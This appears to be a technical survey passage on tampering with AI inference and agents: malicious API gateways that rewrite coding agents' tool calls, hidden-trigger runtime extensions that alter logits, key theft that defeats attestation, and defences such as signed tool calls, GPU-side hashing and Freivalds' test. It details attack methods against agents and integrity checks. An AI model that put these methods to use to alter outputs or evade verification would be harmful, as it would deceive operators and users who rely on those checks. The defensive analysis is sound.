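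Even a gateway run by an honest operator may forward requests to a service that someone else has compromised. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. This traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. They also counted 401 sessions in which the agent was already running autonomously, so an attacker in the same position could have inserted commands that no one would have had to approve.

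Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 gateways. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, they report no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to harmless requests about code and software setup. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2 percent of gateways inserted code, a random sample of 20 would include no such gateway about 65 percent of the time. The requests also included no secrets or long conversations, and some attacks may activate only when those are present.

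Wu and colleagues found that four gateways returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the requests had forbidden them. The calls named a dummy tool, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. An error in translating between message formats could have caused them.

Some services answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one service's "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. A customer's log would then record the wrong model as the source of the answers.

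### What a rewritten tool call can do

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their own gateway to test what happens after an application receives an altered response, which field studies of gateways don't show. The gateway changed one field in the model's answer, then had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. The attack succeeded 81.2 percent of the time on simulated banking tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

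On another benchmark, it redirected agents built on five models in 89.1 percent of tasks, compared with 42.6 percent for prompt injection, which plants malicious instructions in what the model reads. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted instructions, while a gateway attack doesn't depend on that.

An altered action can also pass later checks. In one test, the coding agent Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. The model wrote a correct fix that made users' text safe to display, but the gateway replaced one function name in it, which let an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. All the tests passed, and the agent reported that the fix was verified.

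Across 60 runs on Django bugs, the code failed a hidden security test 69.0 percent of the time under attack and 10.5 percent of the time without an attack. Only 51.7 percent of the attacked patches passed the public tests, compared with about 60 percent of the others. These results don't support the paper's introduction, which implies that the public tests still passed in all of the successful attacks.

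In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a test that compares two sets of responses flagged 54.2 percent of the attacked runs, although they argue that the altered responses are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones. The rewriting also roughly doubles the tokens used on each altered turn, which a customer who pays the provider directly could notice on the bill.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 malicious tool calls into three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs in each setting. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them, even in more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction was only an instruction to the model, so the inserted calls still ran. Depending on the model, the attack reduced the share of tasks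 completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a user would have little reason to suspect it.

### Whether a person would notice

A company could have a person approve every action, but people may not notice a convincing forgery. The best evidence comes from medicine, where *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes neural networks trained to add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it. The attack alters scans in the hospital network, between the scanner and the radiologist's screen, and doesn't involve compromised AI software.

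With a hospital's permission, the team took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then used it to intercept a scan of a medical dummy. They tested the radiologists separately, on scans they had taken from a public collection and altered.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. For the first 80 scans, they didn't know about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the patients to whose scans the researchers had added it, and found no cancer in 94 percent of those from whose scans the researchers had removed it. (The paper's detailed table gives 90 percent for removals if one counts patients instead of individual growths.)

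The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. Their error rates were still 60 percent for added cancers and 87 percent for removed ones. Both figures are rough, because each comes from only 15 readings, with three radiologists reading the same five scans. The radiologists also suspected that some genuine scans had been altered.

A human reviewer did catch cruder tampering. The researchers used software to paste ready-made tumours into ten scans, and one radiologist, who knew to look for fakes, identified all ten.

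A false account number looks like any other, but a clerk approving payments can check it against the invoice, whereas the radiologists had no original scan for comparison. This check works only if the clerk opens the invoice from a source that the compromised software can't alter.

### Checking the action outside the model's software

The company can have a payment service on a separate machine make the final decision, using its own list of suppliers and accounts that the agent can't edit. The service would reject 9082 whatever the model's log showed. It would miss an inflated amount or duplicate payment to a genuine supplier unless it also compared each payment with the order. It would also miss fraud by an attacker already on the list.

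The check has to be independent of the gateway. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the agents' built-in reviews failed because their requests passed through the same gateway as the attack. A list of permitted web domains and software packages stopped 31 to 44 percent of the malicious calls, but it could not recognise attacks that involved neither a domain nor a package. A separate language model with its own direct connection stopped 39 to 64 percent. Between 9 and 53 percent of what these checks stopped was legitimate work. A supplier list should do better, because a payment has only a few fields to check.

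### Binding the approval to the transaction

If a person clicks "approve" in the same application that the attacker is deceiving, the software could change the payment afterwards. A separate device can prevent this by displaying the details and computing a code from them:

code = MAC(k; account, amount, invoice number),

where MAC is a message authentication code and k is a secret key that only the device and the bank hold. The bank repeats the calculation on the order it receives. If someone has changed 4417 to 9082 since the approval, the codes don't match and the bank rejects the order.

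The method does not detect a change made before the approval. The device would then display 9082 and compute a valid code for it, and the clerk would have to spot the error. Nobody can carefully check 2,000 payments a night, so a company would probably require approval only for large sums or new accounts, and an attacker could avoid both.

### Delaying irreversible steps

A delay allows time for other people and records to reveal the error. Suppose malicious code alters one payment an hour and the company discovers the problem after 30 hours. Without a delay, 30 altered payments have gone out. If the bank holds every payment for 24 hours, only about six have gone out, and the company can cancel the rest.

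The delay doesn't help if discovery takes weeks, as it might when a supplier doesn't expect the money until the end of the month. It also doesn't help with actions that do their damage immediately, such as sending a password to an attacker. The company could apply the delay only to accounts it has never paid before. That would catch the payment to account 9082 and keep routine payments on time, but it would miss altered amounts to existing suppliers.

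### Keeping separate records of inputs and outputs

The provider's log in the example already contains 4417. If the application could get that record without going through the gateway and compare it with the tool call before paying, it would detect the change. A comparison at the end of the month would identify the gateway as the likely source of the change, but only after the application had paid.

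Luo and colleagues built a system called sign-c that makes the comparison before the agent acts. A program on the provider's side signs the function name and inputs of each tool call, and a program beside the agent verifies the signature. The gateway can still read what it needs to forward the message, but it can't change the signed parts without detection. In their tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and raised no false alarms on 694 genuine ones, with a typical delay of about 3 milliseconds. Sign-c needs the provider's cooperation, and the tests didn't cover every way an honest gateway might reformat a message.

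The system doesn't sign ordinary text, so a gateway could still alter a written recommendation that a person then follows. It does sign requests, but software on the company's own computer could alter an invoice before the system signs the request. An untouched copy of each incoming invoice, stored on another machine, would expose that change. If the tampering happens inside the provider's runtime, neither the signed request nor the invoice copy reveals the source of a false number. If malicious code there raises the logits for 9082, the provider logs 9082 as the model's answer and gives it a valid signature.

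## Proving and restricting which software runs

To rely on a provider's signed answer, a customer also needs evidence about the software that produced it. Four claims about software are easy to confuse, and each needs its own method:

| Claim | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The named publisher released this file | Signing | Whether the file is harmless |
| The binary comes from this source code | Reproducible builds | Whether the source code is harmless |
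| The machine loaded these files | Measured boot with attestation | What the files do after loading |
| The code can reach only these data and functions | Access restriction | What the code does with the access it has |

### Who published the code

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short value that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This check would have stopped the fake torchtriton package, because the person who uploaded it to PyPI didn't have PyTorch's private key.

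Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, ties each signature to a developer's online identity and records it in a public log. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose using it for AI models too, so that publishers could sign a model and prove properties of its training data. The log helps only if someone monitors it. A maintainer might then notice a release that nobody on the team had made, but the log wouldn't prevent it. A malicious release can also carry a genuine signature, as LiteLLM's did in October.

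### Whether the binary matches its source

A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Independent developers can then build the program themselves and compare its hash with that of the published file. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp that the compiler writes into the file.

A rebuild could have exposed that LiteLLM release, but it would not expose malicious code in the source or a compromised compiler that all the builders use. Outsiders also can't rebuild the libraries that chip manufacturers supply only as binaries. Comparing builds is also harder with TensorRT, which times several routines on the chip and keeps the fastest, so two untampered builds of the same model can produce different engines.

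### What the machine loaded

Attestation begins when the verifier, a program the customer controls, sends the machine a random number called a nonce. The machine has to include the nonce in its signed reply. Otherwise, an attacker could save a good reply before tampering with the machine and send it again afterwards. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the match between the sent and returned nonces as one of the verifier's results.

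The evidence comes from measured boot. Before the machine starts a component, software that is already running computes the component's hash and combines it with a running value:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A protected register holds m and accepts only this operation, so software can add to the chain but can't erase an entry. Malicious code therefore can't remove its own hash, which the machine recorded before the code ran.

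This simplified example uses three-digit numbers. Each new value is the last three digits of the old value times 31 plus the component's hash. The machine starts from 0 and loads a driver with hash 412, a runtime library with hash 087 and an extension with hash 655. In the last column, an attacker has changed the library, so its hash is 530.

| Component | Approved software | Changed library |
|---|---|---|
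| Driver | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 31 × 0 + 412 = 412 |
| Runtime library | 31 × 412 + 87 = 12,859 → 859 | 31 × 412 + 530 = 13,302 → 302 |
| Extension | 31 × 859 + 655 = 27,284 → 284 | 31 × 302 + 655 = 10,017 → 017 |

The driver and extension are the same in both cases, but the final value is 017 instead of 284. The order also matters, since loading the approved extension before the approved library would give 324.

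An attacker could easily beat the toy rule by replacing the extension with one whose hash is 922, which would bring the final value back to 284. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

The hardware then signs the final value and the nonce with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the value with approved ones. If each of the three components has ten approved versions, there are 1,000 acceptable final values. Machines therefore often also send a list of the individual hashes. The verifier recomputes the chain from the list, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and looks up each hash separately.

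*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version of attestation. The GPU derives its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret stored in its fuses, so a change to that firmware changes the key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, three of which it gets from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the driver is compromised. It compares the GPU's measurements with reference values (called "golden" measurements in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*) from an NVIDIA service.

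A failed comparison provides protection only if the verifier can withhold something the machine needs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a design in which the customer can supply an encrypted model, and the verifier releases the decryption key only if the evidence from the CPU and the GPU is acceptable.

### From a matching value to trust

A matching value is good evidence that a machine will run the model correctly only if:

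- the hardware's signing key is secret,
- the measurement covers every component that could alter the result,
- the approved code is harmless, and
- nothing changes after the measurement.

### Stealing the signing key

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker puts a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

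The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker can't read the data but can tell when it repeats. To make a signature, the processor generates a secret number, k, and works through it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects an entry from a table in memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry while the processor fills the table, and can later recognise which entry the processor reads. If each group has four bits, 64 reads reveal a 256-bit k. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, anyone who knows k can compute the private key d from one signature (r, s):

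d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n),

where z is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false reports about software that had no protection. For the GPU, they presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They ran a language model interface outside any protected area and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

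The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which Chuang and colleagues needed in order to steer the data to the one memory channel they could observe. A dishonest data-centre operator could do this, but someone who uploads a malicious package could not. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. Some services have started to verify that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors. Their customers again have to trust the data centre's operator, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

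### What NVIDIA's protected boundary contains

Cloud providers usually run a customer's software in a virtual machine, called the guest, on a computer whose own operating system is called the host. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends a guest's hardware protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the customer verifies two signed reports, one from the Intel processor about the guest and one from the GPU. The hardware protects prompts, weights and activations in the guest, on the connection to the GPU and in the GPU's memory.

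The driver is inside this boundary. NVIDIA says it runs in the CPU's trusted execution environment and moves data to the GPU through an encrypted buffer. The system also encrypts and signs commands and GPU routines before they cross the connection. The application, framework, runtime and extensions also run in the guest. NVIDIA offers another arrangement in which the customer controls the whole host, and the host's software and administrators remain trusted.

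The boundary therefore keeps the cloud provider out, but it doesn't separate the components inside the guest from one another. An extension such as AiSpy could read the decrypted tensors in the guest and change a logit, just as on an ordinary machine, and the hardware would then protect the altered logit from the host.

The GPU's report doesn't cover such an extension. NVIDIA's published reference values cover the GPU's hardware settings, its firmware and the driver microcode that runs on the GPU. A developer asked what "driver" means here in a forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Microcode is only the part of the driver that the GPU executes, so the measurement probably leaves out the larger part in the guest's operating system. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a separate procedure for checking that the guest's driver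 is an official NVIDIA release, because the driver sets up the secure session on which the GPU's own attestation depends.

For everything else, the customer depends on the measurement of the guest. A measurement at launch can cover an extension that is already in the virtual machine's image. To cover packages that programs download later, the guest must also measure new files before running them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls NVIDIA's part proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

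In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues use a Rockchip processor for Android devices and run Rockchip's unmodified driver software inside a protected virtual machine that has direct access to the neural accelerator. They reduced the virtual machine's image to about 17 megabytes, so there is less code to trust, but the operator still has to trust a closed-source driver.

### GuardAIn

In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues take the opposite approach. They trust only the accelerator, a Huawei Ascend 910A, and not the host's operating system, driver, runtime or framework.

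The model's provider encrypts the weights and the compiled operators, and the data's owner encrypts the input. The host copies the encrypted data to the accelerator and sends the command to run the model. The accelerator's firmware first removes the host's access to that memory. It then checks and decrypts the contents, runs the model, encrypts the logits with the data owner's key, and only then lets the host copy the result. A malicious driver on the host can't add 5 to a logit, because it never has access to the unencrypted value, and the data owner would detect any change to the encrypted one.

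The host still sends the list of tasks, so it could try to insert an extra one, such as copying the weights to the output. Task attestation is meant to prevent this. For example, a model might have one operator to copy data in, one to multiply matrices and one to copy the result out. The provider computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each operator's code and another for the sequence of those MACs. The accelerator recomputes them all before it runs anything and stops if any don't match. Adding, removing or reordering an operator changes the sequence, so its MAC no longer matches.

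Each task also contains the address of the operator's data. The published protocol authenticates the addresses of the operators' code but includes no equivalent check for the data addresses. If the firmware doesn't check them some other way, a malicious host might be able to make an operator use the wrong weights.

GuardAIn slows large models very little. It generally added less than 0.1 percent to inference time on versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo, a much smaller model, it added 16 percent for inputs of 50 tokens and 0.9 percent for inputs of 2,000. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer, but the increase was only about 0.17 seconds.

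GuardAIn serves one customer on one accelerator at a time. The host can still see the model's structure and refuse to run the model. Dhar and colleagues give an informal security analysis, not a proof. GuardAIn also requires modified firmware, so in practice customers depend on the manufacturer to offer it.

| Design | Software the customer must trust | Software outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
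| NVIDIA, protected guest | GPU firmware, driver, runtime, framework and extensions in the guest | Host operating system and hypervisor |
| ASGARD | Driver and runtime in the virtual machine, plus a small hypervisor and the phone's secure monitor | The phone's main operating system and its apps |
| GuardAIn | Accelerator firmware and the provider's compiled operators | Everything on the host |

GuardAIn excludes more of the threats discussed here than the other approaches do. But a tampered compiler on the provider's machine could put a backdoor in the operators before the provider computes the codes, and the accelerator would then accept the backdoored version as genuine.

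### A signed extension that is malicious

Suppose the author of a runtime extension hides AiSpy's code in it, publishes the source and signs the release. An operator tests the extension's speed and accuracy, finds nothing wrong and adds its hash to the approved list, so the extension passes every later check.

| Case | Signature | Rebuild from source | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file after its release | Fails | Differs | Fails |
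| An attacker hijacks the publisher's pipeline | Valid | Differs | Passes if the operator approved the release |
| The source code itself is malicious | Valid | Matches | Passes if the operator approved the release |
| An attacker changes the program in memory | Valid | Matches | Passes |

Attestation enforces the operator's approval, so it can't stop malicious software that the operator's review missed. Hasan's FAARM has the same limit with firmware. The malware scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tried wouldn't have helped the reviewer much. Once someone discovers a malicious release, the operator can still use attestation records to find which machines loaded it.

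### Checking the model in GPU memory

Software usually checks a model's hash on the CPU and then copies the model to the GPU, so an attacker can change the weights in between. According to Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can also take several minutes, which discourages operators from repeating the check.

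*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes the hash after the weights reach the GPU's memory. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes all the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The software compares this value with the one the publisher signed. Four megabytes of weights make 512 blocks and require nine rounds of pairing. Changing a single weight changes its block's hash and every later hash that depends on it. Sentry can also keep a hash for each layer, which would show where the change was.

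The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The language model GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, and a 269-fold speedup would reduce that to about a tenth of a second. At that speed, an operator could check the model every time it loads. One reason Gan and Ghodsi give for such checks is an insider attack in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's models.

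Sentry hashes each example in a dataset and adds up the hashes, so the total is the same in any order. This allows the training software to shuffle the examples, but it also prevents Sentry from detecting an attack that only reorders them. The total is complete only after the last batch, and by then the model may already have learned from a poisoned example.

Sentry is meant to detect tampering before the weights or data reach the GPU, and it relies on the checking software being sound. An extension could overwrite a weight just after the check. If the operator repeated the check every minute, the extension could restore the original weight before each check. When Sentry signs a model, it also copies the publisher's private key into GPU memory, where a compromised driver on the publisher's machine could read it.

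Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose putting the check and the model in the same protected area. Their paper lists faster checking as available now, but the protected part of the design, hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification all depend on an Intel extension called TDX Connect. They say the design removes the gap between checking the model and using it. It removes the copying step, but an attacker with access to the protected area could still change the weights after the check.

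They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That seems optimistic for many GPUs, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 terabyte a second, the lower end of the range they give for GPU memory.

### Following the program as it runs

An attacker can also misuse approved code without changing any of it, so a hash of the code stays the same. When a GPU routine calls a function, it stores the return address in a predictable place in memory. If a bug lets the routine write past the end of an array, an attacker who controls the input may be able to overwrite that address and make the GPU continue from somewhere else in the program.

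*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) detects such jumps with control-flow attestation. Before deployment, the operator makes a map of which blocks of code may follow which. While the program runs, inserted instructions record the blocks that execute, and a verifier compares the record with the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard records one entry per warp instead of one per thread, which makes the record up to 32 times smaller.

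WarpGuard also covers the point where the CPU starts a GPU routine. For each of these points in the application, a policy lists the routines that may run there and how many threads they may use. For example, on a robot with several approved models, an attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another that nearly always outputs "no obstacle". Both models would pass an integrity check, but the policy allows only the detector at that point.

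The researchers tested one attack on a small NVIDIA Jetson computer. The attack redirected a routine to a function that adds 10 instead of 1, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump. The abstract also claims that the evaluation showed detection of attacks on the handover between CPU and GPU, but the paper supports this only with an argument. The prototype printed a summary for a person to inspect instead of checking the policies automatically, and it collected the CPU's records without verifying them.

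The prototype's check on GPU routines may be weak too. It computes a hash from each instruction's position and operation code. If the hash leaves out the numbers the instructions use, as the description suggests, an attacker could change "add 1" to "add 10" without affecting it. The hash function, FNV-1a, also wasn't designed to resist deliberate forgery.

Recording every block slowed eight image-processing models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, compared with 1.9 to 6.9 when only the start of each function was recorded. The classifier ResNet-50 processed 20.5 images a second with the detailed record and 82.1 with the simpler one, so only the simpler record could keep up with a camera taking 30 frames a second. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which seems fair only for the simpler record. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions,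 and NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available hardware tracing that could replace them.

WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA runtime, so it offers no defence if an attacker controls one of them. If a malicious extension is already present when the operator makes the map, its behaviour becomes part of the map. An extension added later that starts its own GPU routine should trigger an alarm, because its hash is unknown. But WarpGuard's threat model excludes most attacks that change only data, such as overwriting a logit. The map also can't include GPU routines that PyTorch generates while the program runs.

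### Access rules for extensions

An operator can also limit what an extension may do, regardless of who wrote it. A rule could specify which tensors the extension may read, which it may write, and whether it may open files, use the network or keep data between inferences. To enforce such a rule on native code, the runtime would have to run the extension in a separate process.

Some attacks would then fail. An extension that resizes pictures doesn't need permission to write logits. An extension that can't use the network would need another way to send out stolen activations, and one that can't keep data between inferences can't delay an attack until a pedestrian has been in view for three frames in a row.

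Permissions are hard to restrict because legitimate optimisations need many of the permissions that attacks use. Quantisation changes every weight. Compilers remove operations from the graph by merging them, and language model software keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

AiSpy's TensorRT plugin reads the activations of the next-to-last layer and writes the logits. The operator could forbid extensions from doing both, but this would also block a legitimate extension that computes the last layer, which turns those activations into logits. In the pedestrian example, the legitimate and malicious extensions have identical permissions. The legitimate one computes "clear road" as w·h + 0.4, and the malicious one adds 1.0 to that result only when it detects the trigger.

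The size of a change isn't a reliable sign of abuse. A legitimate extension that lowers numerical precision changes most logits a little. If the logit for "pedestrian" is 0.05 above the next highest, a malicious extension can reverse the decision by lowering it by 0.06, which may look like rounding.

One compromise is to compute the last layer with reviewed code and let outside extensions speed up only the earlier layers. The malicious extension could then no longer write the logits directly. It could still alter an earlier activation so that the last layer produced the wrong answer, but this is harder to control.

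## Checking that the computation was done correctly

Signing, attestation and access rules concern the software that produces an answer. An operator can also check the answer itself, whatever software produced it, and accept it only if the check passes. A malicious extension could still change a logit, but the operator would reject the result.

Checking the computation means confirming that the output y equals f(x, w), where x is the recorded input, w is the approved weights and f is the approved sequence of operations. In most methods, the model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights in advance, usually a hash, so that nobody can substitute other weights later. The operator still has to trust the checking program, but it can be much smaller than the stack it checks, or run on a machine the attacker can't reach.

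### Rerunning the model on an independent stack

The simplest check is to run the recorded input through the same model on a second machine and compare the answers. This can expose a change to the input tensor, the weights or the logits, even if the operator doesn't know what triggers the attack.

The two machines should share as little software as possible, because the same malicious extension on both would give the same false answer twice. But the less they share, the less their results agree even when neither is compromised. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference system that fixes the driver and library versions. Its outputs matched bit for bit in every test on the same type of GPU, even on different hosts, but in none of the tests that compared an A100 with an H100. An operator who wants exact matches therefore needs two nearly identical stacks, and a single compromised driver release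 could make both give the same false answer.

Language models magnify small differences, because one different token changes everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 configurations in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. A verifier therefore feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into the model together and compares the numbers at each position, instead of generating its own answer. This is also faster, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports three to five times the throughput of generation.

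Integer arithmetic could allow exact comparison across different stacks, because integers add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) combines 8-bit integers with scale factors that are powers of two, so the final scaling step cannot introduce rounding differences. The provider would have to run the model in that form.

### Setting a tolerance

Without exact matches, the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, describe two ways to set this tolerance for each operation in a network. One is to calculate the worst possible rounding error. If a program adds n numbers one at a time, the error is at most

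γ · Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For the 10,000 squares that Möller and colleagues added up to 1, this allows an error of about 0.0006. The H100's actual error was about 0.000001, some 600 times smaller, so a tampered total that was off by 0.0005 would pass.

The other way to set the tolerance is to measure how much results differ between uncompromised machines. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by 3 as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits. The machines used for calibration must be uncompromised, because a malicious extension on one of them would widen the tolerance to include its own changes.

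### Tampering inside the tolerance

Yao and colleagues then simulated an attacker who may alter the result of every operation as long as each change stays within the limit. The attacker uses gradients to find the changes that most favour a chosen answer. Under the measured limits, none of these attacks succeeded, and 1,000 inputs processed without tampering raised no false alarms. Under the calculated worst-case limits, up to 58.6 percent of attacks on the text classifier BERT-large succeeded. A tighter calculation, which allows a small chance of error, reduced this to zero for BERT-large, but up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B still succeeded.

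The result for the measured limits is less reassuring than it looks, because a real attacker could wait for a close decision. The researchers instead picked the attacker's target answers at random from five groups, sorted by how far each answer was behind the top one. Even in the closest group, the targets for Qwen3-8B were roughly 18 logits behind. The failed attacks on the image classifier ResNet-152 still narrowed the gap by about 0.3 logits on average, and by about 0.9 when the researchers made the limits three times looser. The gap between "pedestrian" and "clear road" in the earlier example was 0.7, so an attack within the looser limits could reverse that decision if the car's model behaved like ResNet-152.

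An operator can treat any answer with a lead that small as undecided. For the car, this would mean assuming the pedestrian is there. The car would sometimes brake unnecessarily, but tampering within the tolerance could no longer make it treat the road as clear.

### Checking a sample

Rerunning every inference is expensive, so an operator may check only a random sample. If the operator checks a share p of the outputs and an attacker alters k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

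1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Checking 1 percent of outputs catches a single altered output 1 percent of the time. If the attacker alters 300 outputs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. These figures assume that rerunning the computation always reveals an altered output.

Sampling therefore works well against a provider that secretly serves everyone a cheaper model, but poorly against an attack that needs to succeed only once. A 1 percent sample would miss a single altered output 99 times in 100. To catch it 95 percent of the time, the operator would have to check 95 percent of outputs. If malicious code altered 20 of the 2,000 payments in the nightly run, a 1 percent sample would catch at least one of them only 18 percent of the time. The operator could do better by checking every large payment and sampling the rest.

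The sample also has to be unpredictable, and the provider has to commit to its answers before learning which ones the operator will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to parts of a single run. The provider hashes the values that pass between blocks of layers and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer then picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side recomputes only those. The customer never sees the weights, and the TEE never has to hold the whole model. But if the network has ten blocks and the customer checks one at random, a change in a single block goes undetected nine times out of ten.

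Yao and colleagues add a financial penalty. The provider puts down a deposit and loses it if a check finds a false result. If checks catch 5 percent of false results and raise no false alarms, a penalty of more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating makes cheating unprofitable. This could deter a provider that wants to save money, but not an outsider who has planted malware in the provider's runtime, because the deposit is the provider's.

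The method can also find where two runs disagree. The two sides split the network's operations into two halves, find the first half in which their results differ by more than the tolerance, and split that half again. For Qwen3-8B, 13 rounds narrowed the search to one operation, and the challenger's extra computation was 0.46 to 1.00 times that of a normal run. An investigator could use this search to tell a changed weight from a changed logit, which comparing only the final answers can't do.

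All of this depends on the second stack being clean and on the recorded input being genuine. Without a clean second stack, the operator can't tell which of two different answers is right.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. The standard method is a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

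Suppose an accelerator has to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but malicious code returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, without multiplying two matrices.

| Vector r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | The test exposes the change |
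| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The test misses the change |

The vector (1, 0) misses the change because it multiplies the second column, where the error is, by zero. Of the four possible vectors of zeros and ones, two expose it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the general argument. If the entry in row j and column k is wrong, and every number in r except the k-th is fixed, changing the k-th number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row j, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, and it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million.

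A single test is stronger if the checker picks the numbers in r from a larger set. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the standard way needs about 69 billion.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the test takes as much work as the computation itself when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector. Generating one token at a time for one user consists largely of such multiplications.

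The attacker also must not know r in advance. An attacker who knew the checker would use (1, 1) could change 50 to 51 and 43 to 42. The second row would still add up to 93, so the false product would pass. The checker must also make sure the matrix it tested is the one the next operation uses. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) does this by freezing the result before choosing the random vectors and letting later steps read only the frozen copy.

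### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses the test to let a TEE work with an untrusted GPU. The TEE sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU, checks each product, and performs the other operations itself. Those other operations make up only about 1.5 percent of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. Even if the GPU, its driver and its libraries were all malicious, a false product would have almost no chance of passing the check.

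Slalom avoids the need for a tolerance by rounding weights and inputs to integers and computing modulo a prime just below 2²⁴. This lowered the models' accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. Slalom tests each layer twice with random numbers from a set of about a million, so a wrong result for a layer has less than a 1 in a trillion chance of passing. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is below 1 in 22 billion.

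Part of the test can be done in advance, because the weights W don't change during inference. The TEE picks a secret vector s and computes Ws once. For each input x and claimed output y, it then only has to check that

y · s = x · (Ws).

If W is the matrix B from the example and x is (1, 2), the correct output is (19, 22). With s = (1, 1), Ws is (11, 15), and both sides equal 41. If the GPU returned (19, 23), the left side would be 42. The check needs one multiplication for each number in the input and output, so it saves work even when the input is a single vector.

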